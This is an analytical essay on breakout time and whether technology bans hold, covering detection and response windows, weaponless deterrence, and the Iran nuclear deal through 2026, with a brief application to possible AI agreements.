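# Breakout time and whether technology bans hold

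## What is breakout time, and when has a ban held?

Breakout time is the time a party to a ban would need, after deciding to break it, to obtain the banned capability in an amount that matters. The term is best known from news about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, but it applies to any agreement under which states give up something they could make again, such as a stock of nerve gas, a disease grown as a weapon, a laser built to blind soldiers or, in recent proposals, an AI system above some level of ability. Some of these agreements have lasted for decades and others have collapsed. One possible explanation is that a ban is more likely to last when breaking it takes a long time, because the other parties then have a chance to notice and respond.

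There are few historical cases on which to test that explanation. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. Her count ranges from the Treaty of Versailles to the Biological Weapons Convention. Only some of these agreements are bans, under which the parties give up a weapon altogether instead of limiting its numbers or location.

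### How much, and by when

Analysts of Iran commonly define breakout time as the time it takes to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon, a definition that a former nuclear safeguards official sets out in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. The figure for "enough" comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. The agency calls this a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material with which it cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

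Breakout time defined this way covers only the production of the material. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* points out that the state would still have to design and build a device and fit it to a missile. One reason to measure the time needed to make the material is that this is arguably the hardest and most expensive step. Convenience is another reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) calls the breakout timeline a proxy for Iran's weapons capability and quotes a State Department official who found it "a useful metric to help quantify" American aims in the talks.

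Stopping the count at one weapon is arbitrary, though. Schelling (2009) argued in *A world without nuclear weapons?* that the useful answer is a schedule of how many weapons a government could mobilise, of what power, and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two. India, which had already produced weapons when Schelling wrote, might have needed a few weeks to make more. FDD (2024), a Washington research institute, reports a schedule of this kind for Iran, estimated by the Institute for Science and International Security in February 2024. Iran could have had enough weapons-grade uranium for seven weapons after one month, nine after two, eleven after three and thirteen after five. American and Israeli air strikes in 2025 and 2026 have since made those figures out of date, but they show that more than half of the material would have come in the first month and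 the rest over the next four.

Which point on such a schedule matters depends on who the rival is. A first bomb can transform the position of a state whose neighbours have none, but one more warhead would have changed nothing between the United States and the Soviet Union, which each had thousands. American officials therefore judged their treaties with Moscow by the risk of missing "militarily significant violations". *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) explains these as violations that might undermine the security of the other parties. A breakout time is therefore of little use unless it specifies how much of the capability would count.

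### Open and secret breakout

A party that breaks a ban, here called a defector, can do so openly. It can announce that it is leaving the agreement, as North Korea did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, or it can start making weapons material in plants that inspectors already watch, accepting that they will see it. Iran Watch's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* separates the legal act of leaving a treaty from the technical achievement of reaching weapons capability before diplomatic pressure or military action can prevent it, and a state can do either without the other.

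The alternative to breakout is secrecy, which *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?* (Acton, 2014) calls "sneak-out". By Acton's count, the IAEA had found six states in violation of their non-proliferation commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six had hidden activities they were required to report, and none had tried to divert declared material under inspection. Acton concludes that would-be proliferators sneak out rather than break out, and that Washington's attention to the speed of Iran's declared plants was misplaced.

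The six cases support him only in part. They include only states that got caught, so we can't learn from them about any that didn't. And if no state has made a dash at a declared plant, that may be because inspection and limits on those plants made a dash look hopeless, in which case the attention to them was not wasted. Still, his point affects how to read published figures. The best-known breakout time, the minimum of one year under the Iran deal, assumed that Iran would use its declared facilities. The Congressional Research Service notes that it did not account for a covert programme, although the US government thought the covert route more likely.

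When a party breaks out openly, the others know at once, and the outcome depends on whether they can act before the defector finishes. A secret breakout will often take longer, because the defector must first build a hidden plant, but the others may find out late or never. Iran resumed tunnelling at a site near Qom in 2006 but didn't declare the enrichment plant there until September 2009, when Western intelligence agencies were about to reveal it.

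### Time to notice and time to act

Detection time is the time from the start of a violation until the other parties know of it. (The IAEA instead uses the term for the time available for detection, and plans the frequency of its inspections around it.) Response time is the time the other parties then need to decide and act effectively. The response window is breakout time minus response time, and the other parties must detect a violation within it to have enough time to respond.

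Suppose two neighbours agree that neither will build a wall across the lane they share. A wall takes ten days to build, and the neighbour who objects needs four days to get a court order and halt the work. That leaves a response window of six days in which to notice the wall. Someone who walks down the lane every other day will notice in time, but someone who walks down it once a week may not. Now suppose one neighbour keeps bricks and mortar in the garden for a shed, which the agreement allows. The wall would then take five days and the window would shrink to one, so even someone who walks by every other day may notice too late. If the court order also took six days instead of four, the window would be negative, and the objector couldn't stop the wall in time even by noticing it immediately.

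The bricks in the garden correspond to what arms control specialists call latency, which means having materials, plants or skills from which a weapon could be made, but not the weapon itself. Schelling compared it to the Swiss army, which does not really exist on an ordinary day but could exist tomorrow if the country decided on it today. Latency is common. Lodgaard, reviewing a book by Matthew Fuhrmann on the subject, reports that latent nuclear powers outnumbered states with nuclear warheads in virtually every year from 1939 to 2012. Latency also does not prove bad intent. An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on security policy, describes Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as countries that could build a bomb quickly, and adds that few if any foreign observers believe they are now trying to.

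Verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement, mainly affects detection time. Vaynman observes that more intrusive monitoring makes violations both more likely to be caught and faster to catch. How good verification has to be depends on the response window, and American practice reflected this by the 1970s. Woolf recounts that the United States then regarded a treaty as adequately verifiable if it had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. The Reagan administration also wanted to catch lesser violations because of the political damage they did, but the two standards were much alike as described in Senate testimony. SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, reviewed almost forty years of arms control and concluded that the only standard that could sustain a workable system was detection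 in time for an appropriate response.

Response time is the hardest of these quantities to estimate, because it depends mostly on politics. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, warned that the risk of detection deters only violators who also fear the consequences. Many American analysts of the 1970s and 1980s believed that their government lacked either the military means or the political will to respond to Soviet cheating, even if it had the evidence. If they were right, the response time was in effect endless, and even a breakout time of ten years would not have helped. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, adds that when an agreement has many members, cheating that does not endanger most of them may leave nobody willing to enforce it. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East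 Asian governments showed little in Iraq's.

### What it means for a ban to hold

People who disagree about whether a ban worked are often using different standards. A lawyer may ask whether the agreement is still in force, while an inspector will want to know whether its members mostly comply. Everyone else cares whether any state has fielded or used the weapon.

Bans meet one of these standards but fail another more often than one might expect. The Chemical Weapons Convention is in force, and Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* counts it among the most effective agreements there are, yet it has had violators, and pariah states have occasionally used chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but the illicit weapons work that came to light in the former Soviet Union was a large breach of it. The Iran deal is effectively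 dead, and Iran was exceeding its limits from 2019, but as of 2026 Iran does not yet have a nuclear weapon, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities?*. After two rounds of air strikes, it is hard to say how much credit the deal deserves for that.

A country can comply with a ban and still do what the ban was meant to prevent. Before the First World War, the European powers banned poison gas only when it was released from projectiles. Germany used canisters in its first large-scale chlorine attack, at Ypres, and so stayed within the letter of the rule. Countries can also show restraint without a formal agreement, as Lamberth and Scharre note the United States and the Soviet Union did with anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War.

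Even judging a treaty by whether it is still in force can mislead. The 1991 START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons expired at the end of its term in December 2009, after fifteen years of implementation, and a successor followed in 2011. That is different from what happened to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Lamberth and Scharre describe as having crumbled. They place success in arms control on a spectrum, with most agreements somewhere in the middle. That description seems accurate, but it makes it easy to defend any theory by choosing the standard for success after the outcomes are known.

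### A hypothesis that can fail

The claim to test is that bans on capabilities that take long to rebuild hold more often than bans on capabilities that a party can rebuild quickly. Because this is a claim about a tendency, one exception would not refute it, but several would. Exceptions would include bans that lasted for decades on things any industrial state could make again in weeks or months, and bans that broke down on things that take years to rebuild. If bans on both kinds of capability held equally often, breakout time would not explain why some bans hold and others fail.

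A fair test must estimate breakout time from the technology, not from whether the treaty lasted, and apply the same standard for "held" to every case. It must also consider whether anyone wanted the weapon, since a ban on something useless will last whatever its breakout time. Lamberth and Scharre think that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. A narrower version of the claim, also worth considering, is that a ban's success may depend on the response window and whether violations are detected within it, with breakout time only one factor. In that case, a ban with a short breakout time could still hold if the other parties can detect a violation immediately and respond quickly.

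The hypothesis can also be applied to AI, which no comparable ban yet covers. Developers make an AI model by training it, which means running a program over huge amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips for weeks at a time. Compute is the processing capacity of those chips. Their supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the factories that use them, crosses many countries but has a few chokepoints, and the United States used its strength in chip-making equipment to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips from October 2022. Training produces a set of numbers, the model weights, which together with the code to run them make up the model. Weights are files that people can copy, leak or steal, as happened with Meta's LLaMA model. Running a finished model generally takes much less compute than training it. Algorithmic progress means better methods that reduce the compute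 needed to reach a given ability. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute needed for a fixed score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. A defector that had to build its own chip industry would face a long wait, while one that already had the chips and a copy of the weights might face hardly any.

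## Why would a longer breakout time make a ban more stable?

A government that breaks a ban in secret gains nothing until it has the weapon. If the other parties find the programme early enough to stop it, the government has spent money and caused a crisis without getting the weapon. A secret violation therefore benefits the government only if the others fail to find it within the response window, which is breakout time minus response time.

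If nothing else changes, each month added to the breakout time gives other parties another month to detect and respond to a violation. A longer breakout time also reassures parties that do not want to cheat. If they know that no rival could surprise them within a year, they have less reason to start their own programme as a precaution.

### A worked example

Suppose that in a hypothetical programme breakout takes 12 months and response takes 3, which leaves inspectors 9 months to find a violation in time. If they find violations at a constant average rate of 0.1 a month, they need ten months on average, and the probability that they find the violation within t months is 1 − e^(−0.1t), where e is about 2.718. For a window of 9 months, this is 1 − e^(−0.9), or about 59%.

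Now suppose breakout takes only 4 months. The response still takes 3 months, so the window shrinks from 9 months to 1, and the probability falls to about 10%. Cutting breakout time to a third has cut the window to a ninth. Inspectors would have to be nine times as effective, with a rate of 0.9 a month, to bring the probability back to 59%.

| Breakout time | Response time | Response window | Detection rate per month | Chance of detection in time |
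|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 months | 9 months | 0.1 | 59% |
| 4 months | 3 months | 1 month | 0.1 | 10% |
| 4 months | 3 months | 1 month | 0.9 | 59% |
| 12 months | 1 month | 11 months | 0.1 | 67% |
| 4 months | 1 month | 3 months | 0.1 | 26% |

Better monitoring can thus make up for a short breakout time. However, *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) points out that inspectors who see more may also learn military secrets unrelated to the ban. A faster response also helps, especially when breakout is quick. Cutting the response time from 3 months to 1 raises the chance of timely detection from 59% to 67% when breakout takes a year, and from 10% to 26% when it takes 4 months.

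The weakest assumption in the example is that the detection rate is constant. Digging, buying equipment and hiring staff attract attention at different times, and a careful government will put its plant where it expects nobody to look. If the rate there were 0.01 a month, inspectors would have only about a 9% chance of detecting the plant even in the 9-month window. The probability depends on the detection rate multiplied by the length of the window, so a long breakout time does little to help parties that are hardly watching.

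### What happens after detection

Whether a 59% chance of getting caught deters a government from violating a ban depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose it weighs only expected gains against expected losses. At 59%, it will hold back if the loss from getting caught would be at least seven-tenths of the gain from success. At 10%, the loss would have to be about nine and a half times the gain. If it would lose nothing by getting caught, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

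That last case is the one Ikle had warned about. In "After Detection—What?", a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article that Roberts quotes, he distinguished two kinds of military reaction to a violation. In one, the injured parties restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, for example by building the weapons they had given up. But a violator that expects only this has little to fear. Ikle described its view as "heads you lose, tails we're even", since it comes out ahead if nobody catches it and is no worse off if somebody does.

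Other countries could instead go further and leave the violator worse off than if it had never cheated. Ikle thought this a better deterrent, but those countries must be ready for what he called a "double sacrifice", in which they spend more on defence and also risk a faster arms race. He had little faith in milder measures. He thought economic and political sanctions would impress cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and the injured country might care more about other policies than about punishing a violation already complete. He also thought people would forget the violation too quickly for world opinion to be of much use.

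Forty years later, Roberts thought governments had better tools for responding to violations than Ikle foresaw. Many treaties now had their own bodies for handling violations, and states had learned to aim sanctions at particular companies. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, said sanctions were instrumental in getting its leaders to make the decisions Washington wanted. That success now seems more limited, because North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty two years after Roberts wrote.

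Disputes over evidence can also delay a response. Ikle wanted the evidence to strike the public as "authoritative and impartial", but by 2001, according to Roberts, many of America's friends distrusted American claims about other countries' violations. In the 1980s the Reagan administration had failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The Clinton administration later bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and apparently could not persuade critics that anyone had made weapons there. Governments have time for such disputes if breakout takes years, but if it takes weeks, they must either act on evidence that their allies dispute or wait until it is too late.

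Responding to a violation may also destroy the agreement the response was meant to protect. Egel and Vaynman observe that the basic punishment for breaking an arms control treaty is for the other side to break it too, or more often to withdraw. They prefer penalties that leave the treaty standing, such as the "snapback" sanctions in the 2015 Iran deal, which the other parties could reimpose without leaving the deal. Waiting can also preserve a treaty. The Soviet Union breached the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with a radar at Krasnoyarsk, and the treaty survived even though the two governments didn't settle the matter until 1989, years after the violation began. The United States may have been able to wait because a single radar did not amount to a national missile defence.

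### Deterrence without weapons

Jonathan Schell, an American writer and campaigner against nuclear weapons, argued in *The Abolition* (1984) that the ability to rebuild quickly, treated so far as a threat to a ban, could be what holds one together. Ford (2025), in *Struggling with The Bomb*, traces the idea back to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would have run nuclear plants in most of the major countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would probably seize theirs, and the first would have gained nothing.

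Schell applied the same reasoning to a world that had given up its nuclear weapons. He called the idea weaponless deterrence, in which "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". Nations would agree to stay in "a particular, defined state of readiness for nuclear rearmament", as Ford quotes him. If one began to build an arsenal, those it threatened would build their own, and the world would return to something like the old balance of terror. Every government could foresee this, so none would have a reason to begin.

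Nobody can make people forget how to build a bomb, and Schell accepts in a later essay, *The Power of Abolition*, that the latent capacity of nations "can never be entirely erased". A ban that relied on keeping everyone far from the weapon would therefore depend on something its members could only partly control.

Schell also answers Ikle's doubts about whether anyone would respond. If a great power such as Russia broke an abolition agreement, Schell wrote, other countries could stop it only by returning to nuclear weapons themselves. But they would have every reason to do that. A country rearms against a rival for its own safety, whereas it joins sanctions over a distant violation largely as a favour to its partners.

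Readiness may make a ban easier to join, because a country that could rebuild in weeks has less to lose if somebody cheats. The United States has relied on a milder form of this reasoning. According to Ford, a former senior American arms control official, it justified some of its cuts in deployed warheads after the Cold War by its ability to return stored ones to service or build new ones. But it still had thousands of warheads at the time, so its experience is poor evidence about a world with none.

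If other countries respond to a violation by rearming, acting "in time" means catching up before the defector's lead becomes decisive, rather than stopping its first weapon. Suppose two rivals can each rebuild in 4 months. One starts in secret, and the other finds out 2 months later and starts at once. They will have their first weapons in months 4 and 6. If each took 12 months to rebuild, they would have them in months 12 and 14. The lead is 2 months in both cases because the two countries take equally long to rebuild, so it depends only on how long the second takes to notice the violation and decide to respond.

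If a 2-month lead is useless, short breakout times do no harm as long as both sides have them. A longer breakout time still gives the second country more time to respond before any weapon exists. If it finds out after 2 months, a 12-month breakout leaves it 10 months to try talks, sanctions or an attack on the plant, while a 4-month breakout leaves it 2. Brookings (2012), which is sceptical of nuclear abolition, recommends clear rules on how major powers might consider rearming after a violation. Agreeing such rules beforehand would avoid some of the delay, because there would be less to argue about once the race had begun.

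### The reward for starting first

Schelling thought that a short lead could be decisive. He had written about the role of deterrence in total disarmament in 1962, and when abolishing nuclear weapons became a respectable idea again in 2009, he complained that its supporters had not worked through what would happen in a war. No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, but one invented, built and used them before the war ended. Countries that already knew how to build them would need much less time.

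Schelling argues that every responsible government would have to assume that the others would start rebuilding as soon as war broke out or seemed likely, so it would start too. The first to finish could use its few weapons on the enemy's laboratories and plants and demand surrender while it built more. It could instead threaten to use them unless the enemy let in teams to find and dismantle its programme, or it could strike the enemy's leadership. Schelling remarks that all of this would be in self-defence. He considers that a promise to match any rearmament might deter it, and that rivals might agree to rebuild small arsenals together under inspection. But he expects the urge to strike first to dominate, writing that "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt".

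This problem is usually called crisis instability. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes it as a condition in which the advantage of striking first pushes states to escalate quickly for fear of being attacked. That advantage remains even if two states can develop the banned technology equally fast, because the one that starts first will finish first. If it can then attack the other, both states will want to start early.

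Ford (2010), in *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?*, adds several difficulties. Countries would compete to rebuild faster, so their breakout times would keep falling. Each would depend on a few sites whose loss would halt its programme, and those would be obvious targets. One country's decision to rebuild could set off many others, so a model of a race between two countries is too simple. Missile defences would give a threatened country more time to respond, but they would also protect a violator from punishment.

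Equal breakout times would also be hard to maintain. Ford reports that after the Cold War, American weapons laboratories struggled to relearn specialised techniques they had stopped using, even though the country still had a large arsenal to look after. He suspects that dictatorships would find it easier than democracies to keep paying for a capability that nobody is supposed to use. If so, parties that began with equal breakout times could end up with one much faster than the rest. Schell's deterrent would then fail, because the fast party would no longer expect the others to catch up.

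In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) replied that a first few bombs would bring less power than Schelling supposed, because a handful of nuclear weapons is good for destroying cities and destroying cities has never won a war. He added that the major powers would have arranged to answer any violation with a swift conventional attack. In his view, a government thinking about rebuilding would weigh these drawbacks and be well able to resist the temptation to strike first.

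The second point is better because it gives the other parties a response that does not depend on winning the race. Bollfrass's case that they would be willing to respond this way is partly circular, though. He reasons that the powers would never have disarmed unless they already thought nuclear weapons were of little use and had better relations with one another. That may be true, but a ban among such powers would be fairly safe whether rebuilding took a month or ten years. Ford notes that specialists still disagree about whether abolition would have to wait for such a change in world politics, while Schell hoped it would not.

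The disagreement between Schell and Schelling is therefore about how much advantage a short lead gives, which varies with the weapon. A country with the world's only three atomic bombs might well be able to dictate terms, but it is much harder to imagine a country doing so with the only three hundred blinding lasers.

### What to expect from the historical cases

If the basic argument about detection is right, nuclear agreements should hold best where producing the material would take a long time and inspectors visit often, and they should become less stable as a party's breakout time shrinks. The bans on chemical and biological weapons should hold less well. Roberts notes that civilian industries give states substantial latent capability to make such weapons, and that in biology the line between forbidden and permitted work is unclear, which lowers the chance of detection. A ban on blinding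 lasers should fail early if armies could make them quickly and nobody is checking.

If Ikle is right, breakout time should matter less than what happened to earlier violators. A ban should weaken after a government breaks it and gets away with it, even if the weapon takes a long time to build. Egel and Vaynman note that Syria's use of chemical weapons did not lead many other governments to use them, and that North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not lead many others to seek nuclear weapons. They attribute this partly to public exposure and serious efforts at enforcement, so these cases do not show that a ban can survive when violations are ignored.

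If Schell is right, bans on weapons that are quick to rebuild can last between countries that could retaliate in kind, and violators will tend to target victims that can't. Such a ban's survival supports his view only if the parties kept the means to rebuild and their rivals knew it.

Schelling's argument implies that bans on weapons that reward a head start should look sound in peacetime and break down when war is near. Nuclear weapons are the most dangerous case. If a lead of a few weeks would gain a country very little, as with blinding lasers, his argument gives no reason to expect a race, and a ban might last even if everyone could break it quickly.

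## Does breakout time explain the record of nuclear agreements?

American negotiators made a breakout time their explicit goal in the 2015 agreement with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. In March 2015 Antony Blinken, then deputy secretary of state, told Congress that Iran should need at least a year to make enough material for one weapon, which he called "more than enough time to detect and act on any Iranian transgression" (testimony reproduced in Center for Israel Education, 2015). Some proposals for AI agreements now use the same approach.

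### The limits behind the year

Mined uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope uranium-235. Centrifuges raise that share to under 5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) explains that reaching 20% takes about nine-tenths of the effort of reaching 90%. A country's breakout time therefore depends on the number and quality of its centrifuges, how much uranium it has already enriched, and to what level.

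The deal limited all four. Moniz (2015), then American energy secretary, set out the terms in *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Affairs Committee*. Iran would cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from almost 12,000 kilograms to 300, enriched to no more than 3.67%, and stay at that level for fifteen years. It would remove two-thirds of its centrifuges and, for ten years, run just over 5,000 of the oldest type, all at its Natanz plant. It would stop enriching at its underground Fordow plant for fifteen years and slow its research on better centrifuges. Moniz attributed the one-year breakout time to all these limits together. Under separate terms for plutonium, the other material for a bomb, Iran would rebuild its Arak reactor to make much less of it and send the spent fuel abroad.

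Moniz put the breakout time before these limits at two to three months. The Arms Control Association gives the same figure for 2013, before Iran diluted or converted its 20% uranium under an interim agreement, and says that agreement lengthened the breakout time. If so, the official figure should have risen after the interim agreement, and the fact that it didn't suggests it was a rough estimate.

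The deal also improved the chances of detecting a violation. Inspectors monitored Natanz continuously, could visit Fordow daily, and followed the supply chain from uranium to finished centrifuges. If Iran refused them entry to a suspicious site elsewhere, a new procedure would settle the dispute within 24 days. Critics thought 24 days was long enough to hide the evidence. Moniz answered with a case from 2003, when Iran kept inspectors out of a site in Tehran for six months and tried to clean it up, but the inspectors' samples still revealed nuclear activity. A 24-day delay mattered little when the breakout time was a year, but by 2022 it would have been longer than the breakout time itself.

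Barack Obama explained the one-year breakout time by describing an open breakout. If Iran threw out the inspectors and went for a bomb, he said, "we'd have over a year to respond" (BTPM, 2015). This counts the entire breakout time as response time, which is fair for an open breakout but overestimates the time available to respond to a secret one.

### What critics disputed

The time needed to make the material for a weapon is different from the time needed to make the weapon. The Congressional Research Service reports that when the negotiations ended, American intelligence agencies thought Iran would need a year for the remaining steps and could carry them out while it enriched uranium. On that assumption, Iran was about a year from a weapon both before the deal and under it, because even when the uranium would have been ready early, the other work would still have taken a year. Moniz was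 more optimistic and thought the deal's ban on certain weapons-related work added more time to the year.

Even if the total time needed to build a weapon barely changed, the deal lengthened the part of the work that outsiders could see. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, note that producing fissile material gives off detectable emissions or needs large plants, while a weapon can be assembled in small laboratories. Monitors have therefore long concentrated on the material. Without the deal, Iran could have finished the visible work in two or three months and done the rest out of sight.

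The two times have since changed separately. The official estimates for uranium and the earlier estimates for a weapon come from the Congressional Research Service. The later estimates for a weapon come from a May 2026 Reuters report by Slattery, Landay and Banco, which cites unnamed sources on American intelligence.

| Date | Enough uranium for one weapon | A finished weapon |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, before the limits | Two to three months | About a year |
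| Under the deal | About a year | About a year, if Iran did both jobs at once |
| Spring 2022 | As little as one week | About a year |
| Just before the June 2025 strikes | Probably less than one week | Three to six months |
| After the June 2025 strikes | Unclear | Nine months to a year |
| May 2026 | Unclear | Unchanged |

As the deal fell apart, the estimated time to make the uranium dropped from a year to a week, while the estimated time to make the weapon hardly changed for several years. Estimates of the weapon work also vary widely. A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 estimated that Iran would need six months to make the uranium but two years to build a bomb, twice as long as former American officials thought the weapon work might take.

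Another objection was that the one-year breakout time did not cover secret plants. Iran had good reason to prefer them, because inspectors would almost certainly have detected an attempt to break out at a known plant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. Analysts at the Washington Institute worried that the deal let Iran keep developing advanced centrifuges and begin installing them after eight and a half years. A secret plant would need far fewer of these than of older centrifuges, and would need to run them for less time. The deal's main defence against such a plant was to monitor uranium supplies and centrifuge production, because the plant would need both uranium and centrifuges.

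Critics objected most to the expiry dates. In *Testimony by Stephen Rademaker to the House Foreign Relations Committee*, Rademaker accepted that the deal would produce a one-year breakout time but asked why keeping it at a year should matter less after ten or fifteen years. Albright (2015), a former nuclear inspector, warned Congress that Iran might then have better centrifuges and a much shorter breakout time. Obama had conceded much of this in April 2015, when he told NPR that by years 13 to 15 the breakout time might have "shrunk almost down to zero". In August, TheBlaze (2015) reported, he said instead that it would return to roughly its existing level, "a matter of months", and that a practical breakout would take longer than a theoretical one.

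Some of the inspection rights had no end date, so other countries would have kept much of their ability to detect a violation after the limits expired, but they would have had far less time to respond.

### The American withdrawal as a test

In February 2018 the U.S. Intelligence Community put Iran's breakout time at about one year, provided that Iran kept to the deal. This was the breakout time the deal's negotiators had wanted. In March the director general of the IAEA, Yukiya Amano, told its board that Iran was carrying out its commitments and that inspectors had visited every site they needed to. A long breakout time and good inspection were not enough to keep the United States in the deal, and President Donald Trump announced on 8 May that it was leaving.

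Amano confirmed Iran's compliance again the next day, and UN News' *Iran deal represents 'significant verification gain'* (2018) notes that Trump had not accused Iran of breaking the terms. Iran kept complying for some time. The American intelligence assessment of January 2019, which the United States Institute of Peace reproduces, still put Iran's breakout time at about a year. That month the CIA's director, Gina Haspel, told senators that Iran was "technically" in compliance, according to the news agency JNS. She added that Iran was considering reducing its compliance to put pressure on the Europeans.

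Trump's reasons for leaving the nuclear deal included Iran's future breakout time. In *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Trump (2018) said that even a fully compliant Iran could soon be on the verge of breakout, and he called the deal's expiry dates "totally unacceptable". He also complained that inspectors had no unqualified right to enter military sites, that the deal ignored Iran's ballistic missiles and its support for armed groups, and that lifting sanctions had given Iran's government billions of dollars.

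The expected fall in breakout time does not explain why the United States left when it did, although a ban may weaken somewhat as soon as its members expect breakout time to fall, even if the fall is years away. The first of the limits that kept breakout time at a year would not expire until January 2026, so the United States could have stayed for more than seven years with the full year of warning. Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China faced the same expiry dates and stayed. Trump's objections to Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups had nothing to do with breakout time. He made a political bet that sanctions would force Iran into a better agreement, and the expiry dates helped him argue for it.

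The theory also only partly covers this episode. A long breakout time restrains a party that wants the banned weapon, but the United States, which left in 2018, had promised to lift sanctions and could break that promise almost immediately. Trump signed the order to begin restoring them at the end of the speech announcing the withdrawal.

Iran started exceeding the limits a year later, gradually and openly. The Arms Control Association reports that Iranian officials told the IAEA of each step in advance and offered to reverse the steps if the other parties provided the promised sanctions relief. By June 2020, estimates of the breakout time had fallen to between three and six months. In 2023 Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy, put it at about 12 days, according to International Business Times' *Iran Can Make Material For One Nuclear Bomb In Just 12 Days*. The other parties knew about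 the breaches almost as they happened, but Britain, France and Germany did not restore United Nations sanctions until September 2025, about six years after the first breach.

Returning to the limits would have restored only part of the breakout time Iran's program had lost. State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that breakout time would have risen but stayed below a year. Iran could have shipped out uranium and dismantled machines, but its engineers would still have known how to run better centrifuges.

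Yet Iran did not use its short breakout time. From the spring of 2022 until other countries attacked it in June 2025, American officials thought Iran could make enough uranium for a weapon within a week or two. In 2025 the intelligence agencies still publicly judged that it was not building one, and it remained a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The simplest version of the hypothesis, that a state close to a weapon soon takes the last step, fits these three years badly.

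### After the strikes

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days in June 2025 and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running. They attacked again on 28 February 2026, mostly hitting military targets and Iran's leadership. A truce in April did not settle the war. In late August, Ben Ari's *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (2026) described the nuclear programme as unresolved. By September the war was escalating, and Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reported new alarm about Pickaxe Mountain, a nuclear site that Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike.

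The 2025 strikes added several months to the estimated time Iran would need to build a weapon, but they also ended most inspections. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported in November that the IAEA had inspected only one Iranian facility, the Bushehr power plant, since the strikes. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which the agency says could be enough for up to ten bombs after further enrichment. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they had not seen it for seventeen months.

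Inspectors have never seen Iran's newest enrichment plant. Iran declared the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing started that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency told its members in a confidential report on 13 November that it did not know the plant's exact location, its status or "whether it contains nuclear material". Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network under Isfahan, which was among the targets. Iran says talks about inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens further attacks. A deputy foreign minister said three days after the report that inspectors would stay out of the damaged sites until the war had ended for good.

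A breakout estimate means little in these conditions because nobody outside Iran knows the inputs. If rubble has buried the uranium and no plant works, as the Iranian government has suggested, the breakout time could be long. If the Isfahan plant survived and Iran has moved uranium there, it could be much shorter. A single number for both cases would be falsely precise. Before the strikes, inspectors could count Iran's newer centrifuges, though analysts disagreed about how well they performed.

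An estimate of nine months to a year runs from the moment Iran decides to build a weapon, and other governments may not know when that is either. More than a year had passed between the June 2025 strikes and the IAEA's report, so the estimate alone could not rule out an attempt that began soon after the bombing. Other evidence made such an attempt seem unlikely. The American director of national intelligence testified in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment. Stephen N R, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, found no verified evidence by mid-November that Iran had used the absence of inspectors to advance towards a bomb. Such assessments now depend on spies and satellites, with little information from inspectors to check them against.

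The unchanged estimate of May 2026 therefore deserves some caution. Sources told Slattery and colleagues that it had not changed partly because the new American strikes had not concentrated on nuclear sites. But Israel had also killed leading nuclear scientists, and the agencies could not easily tell how much that had slowed the programme. Bombing may have lengthened Iran's breakout time while making a breakout harder to notice, and the chance of catching a violation depends on both, as the worked example showed.

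### What counts as timely

The monthly check of highly enriched uranium follows a general rule. Under its safeguards agreements with non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA aims for "timely detection" of any diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material. It decides what is timely by estimating how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into weapon parts. Its traditional goals are to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

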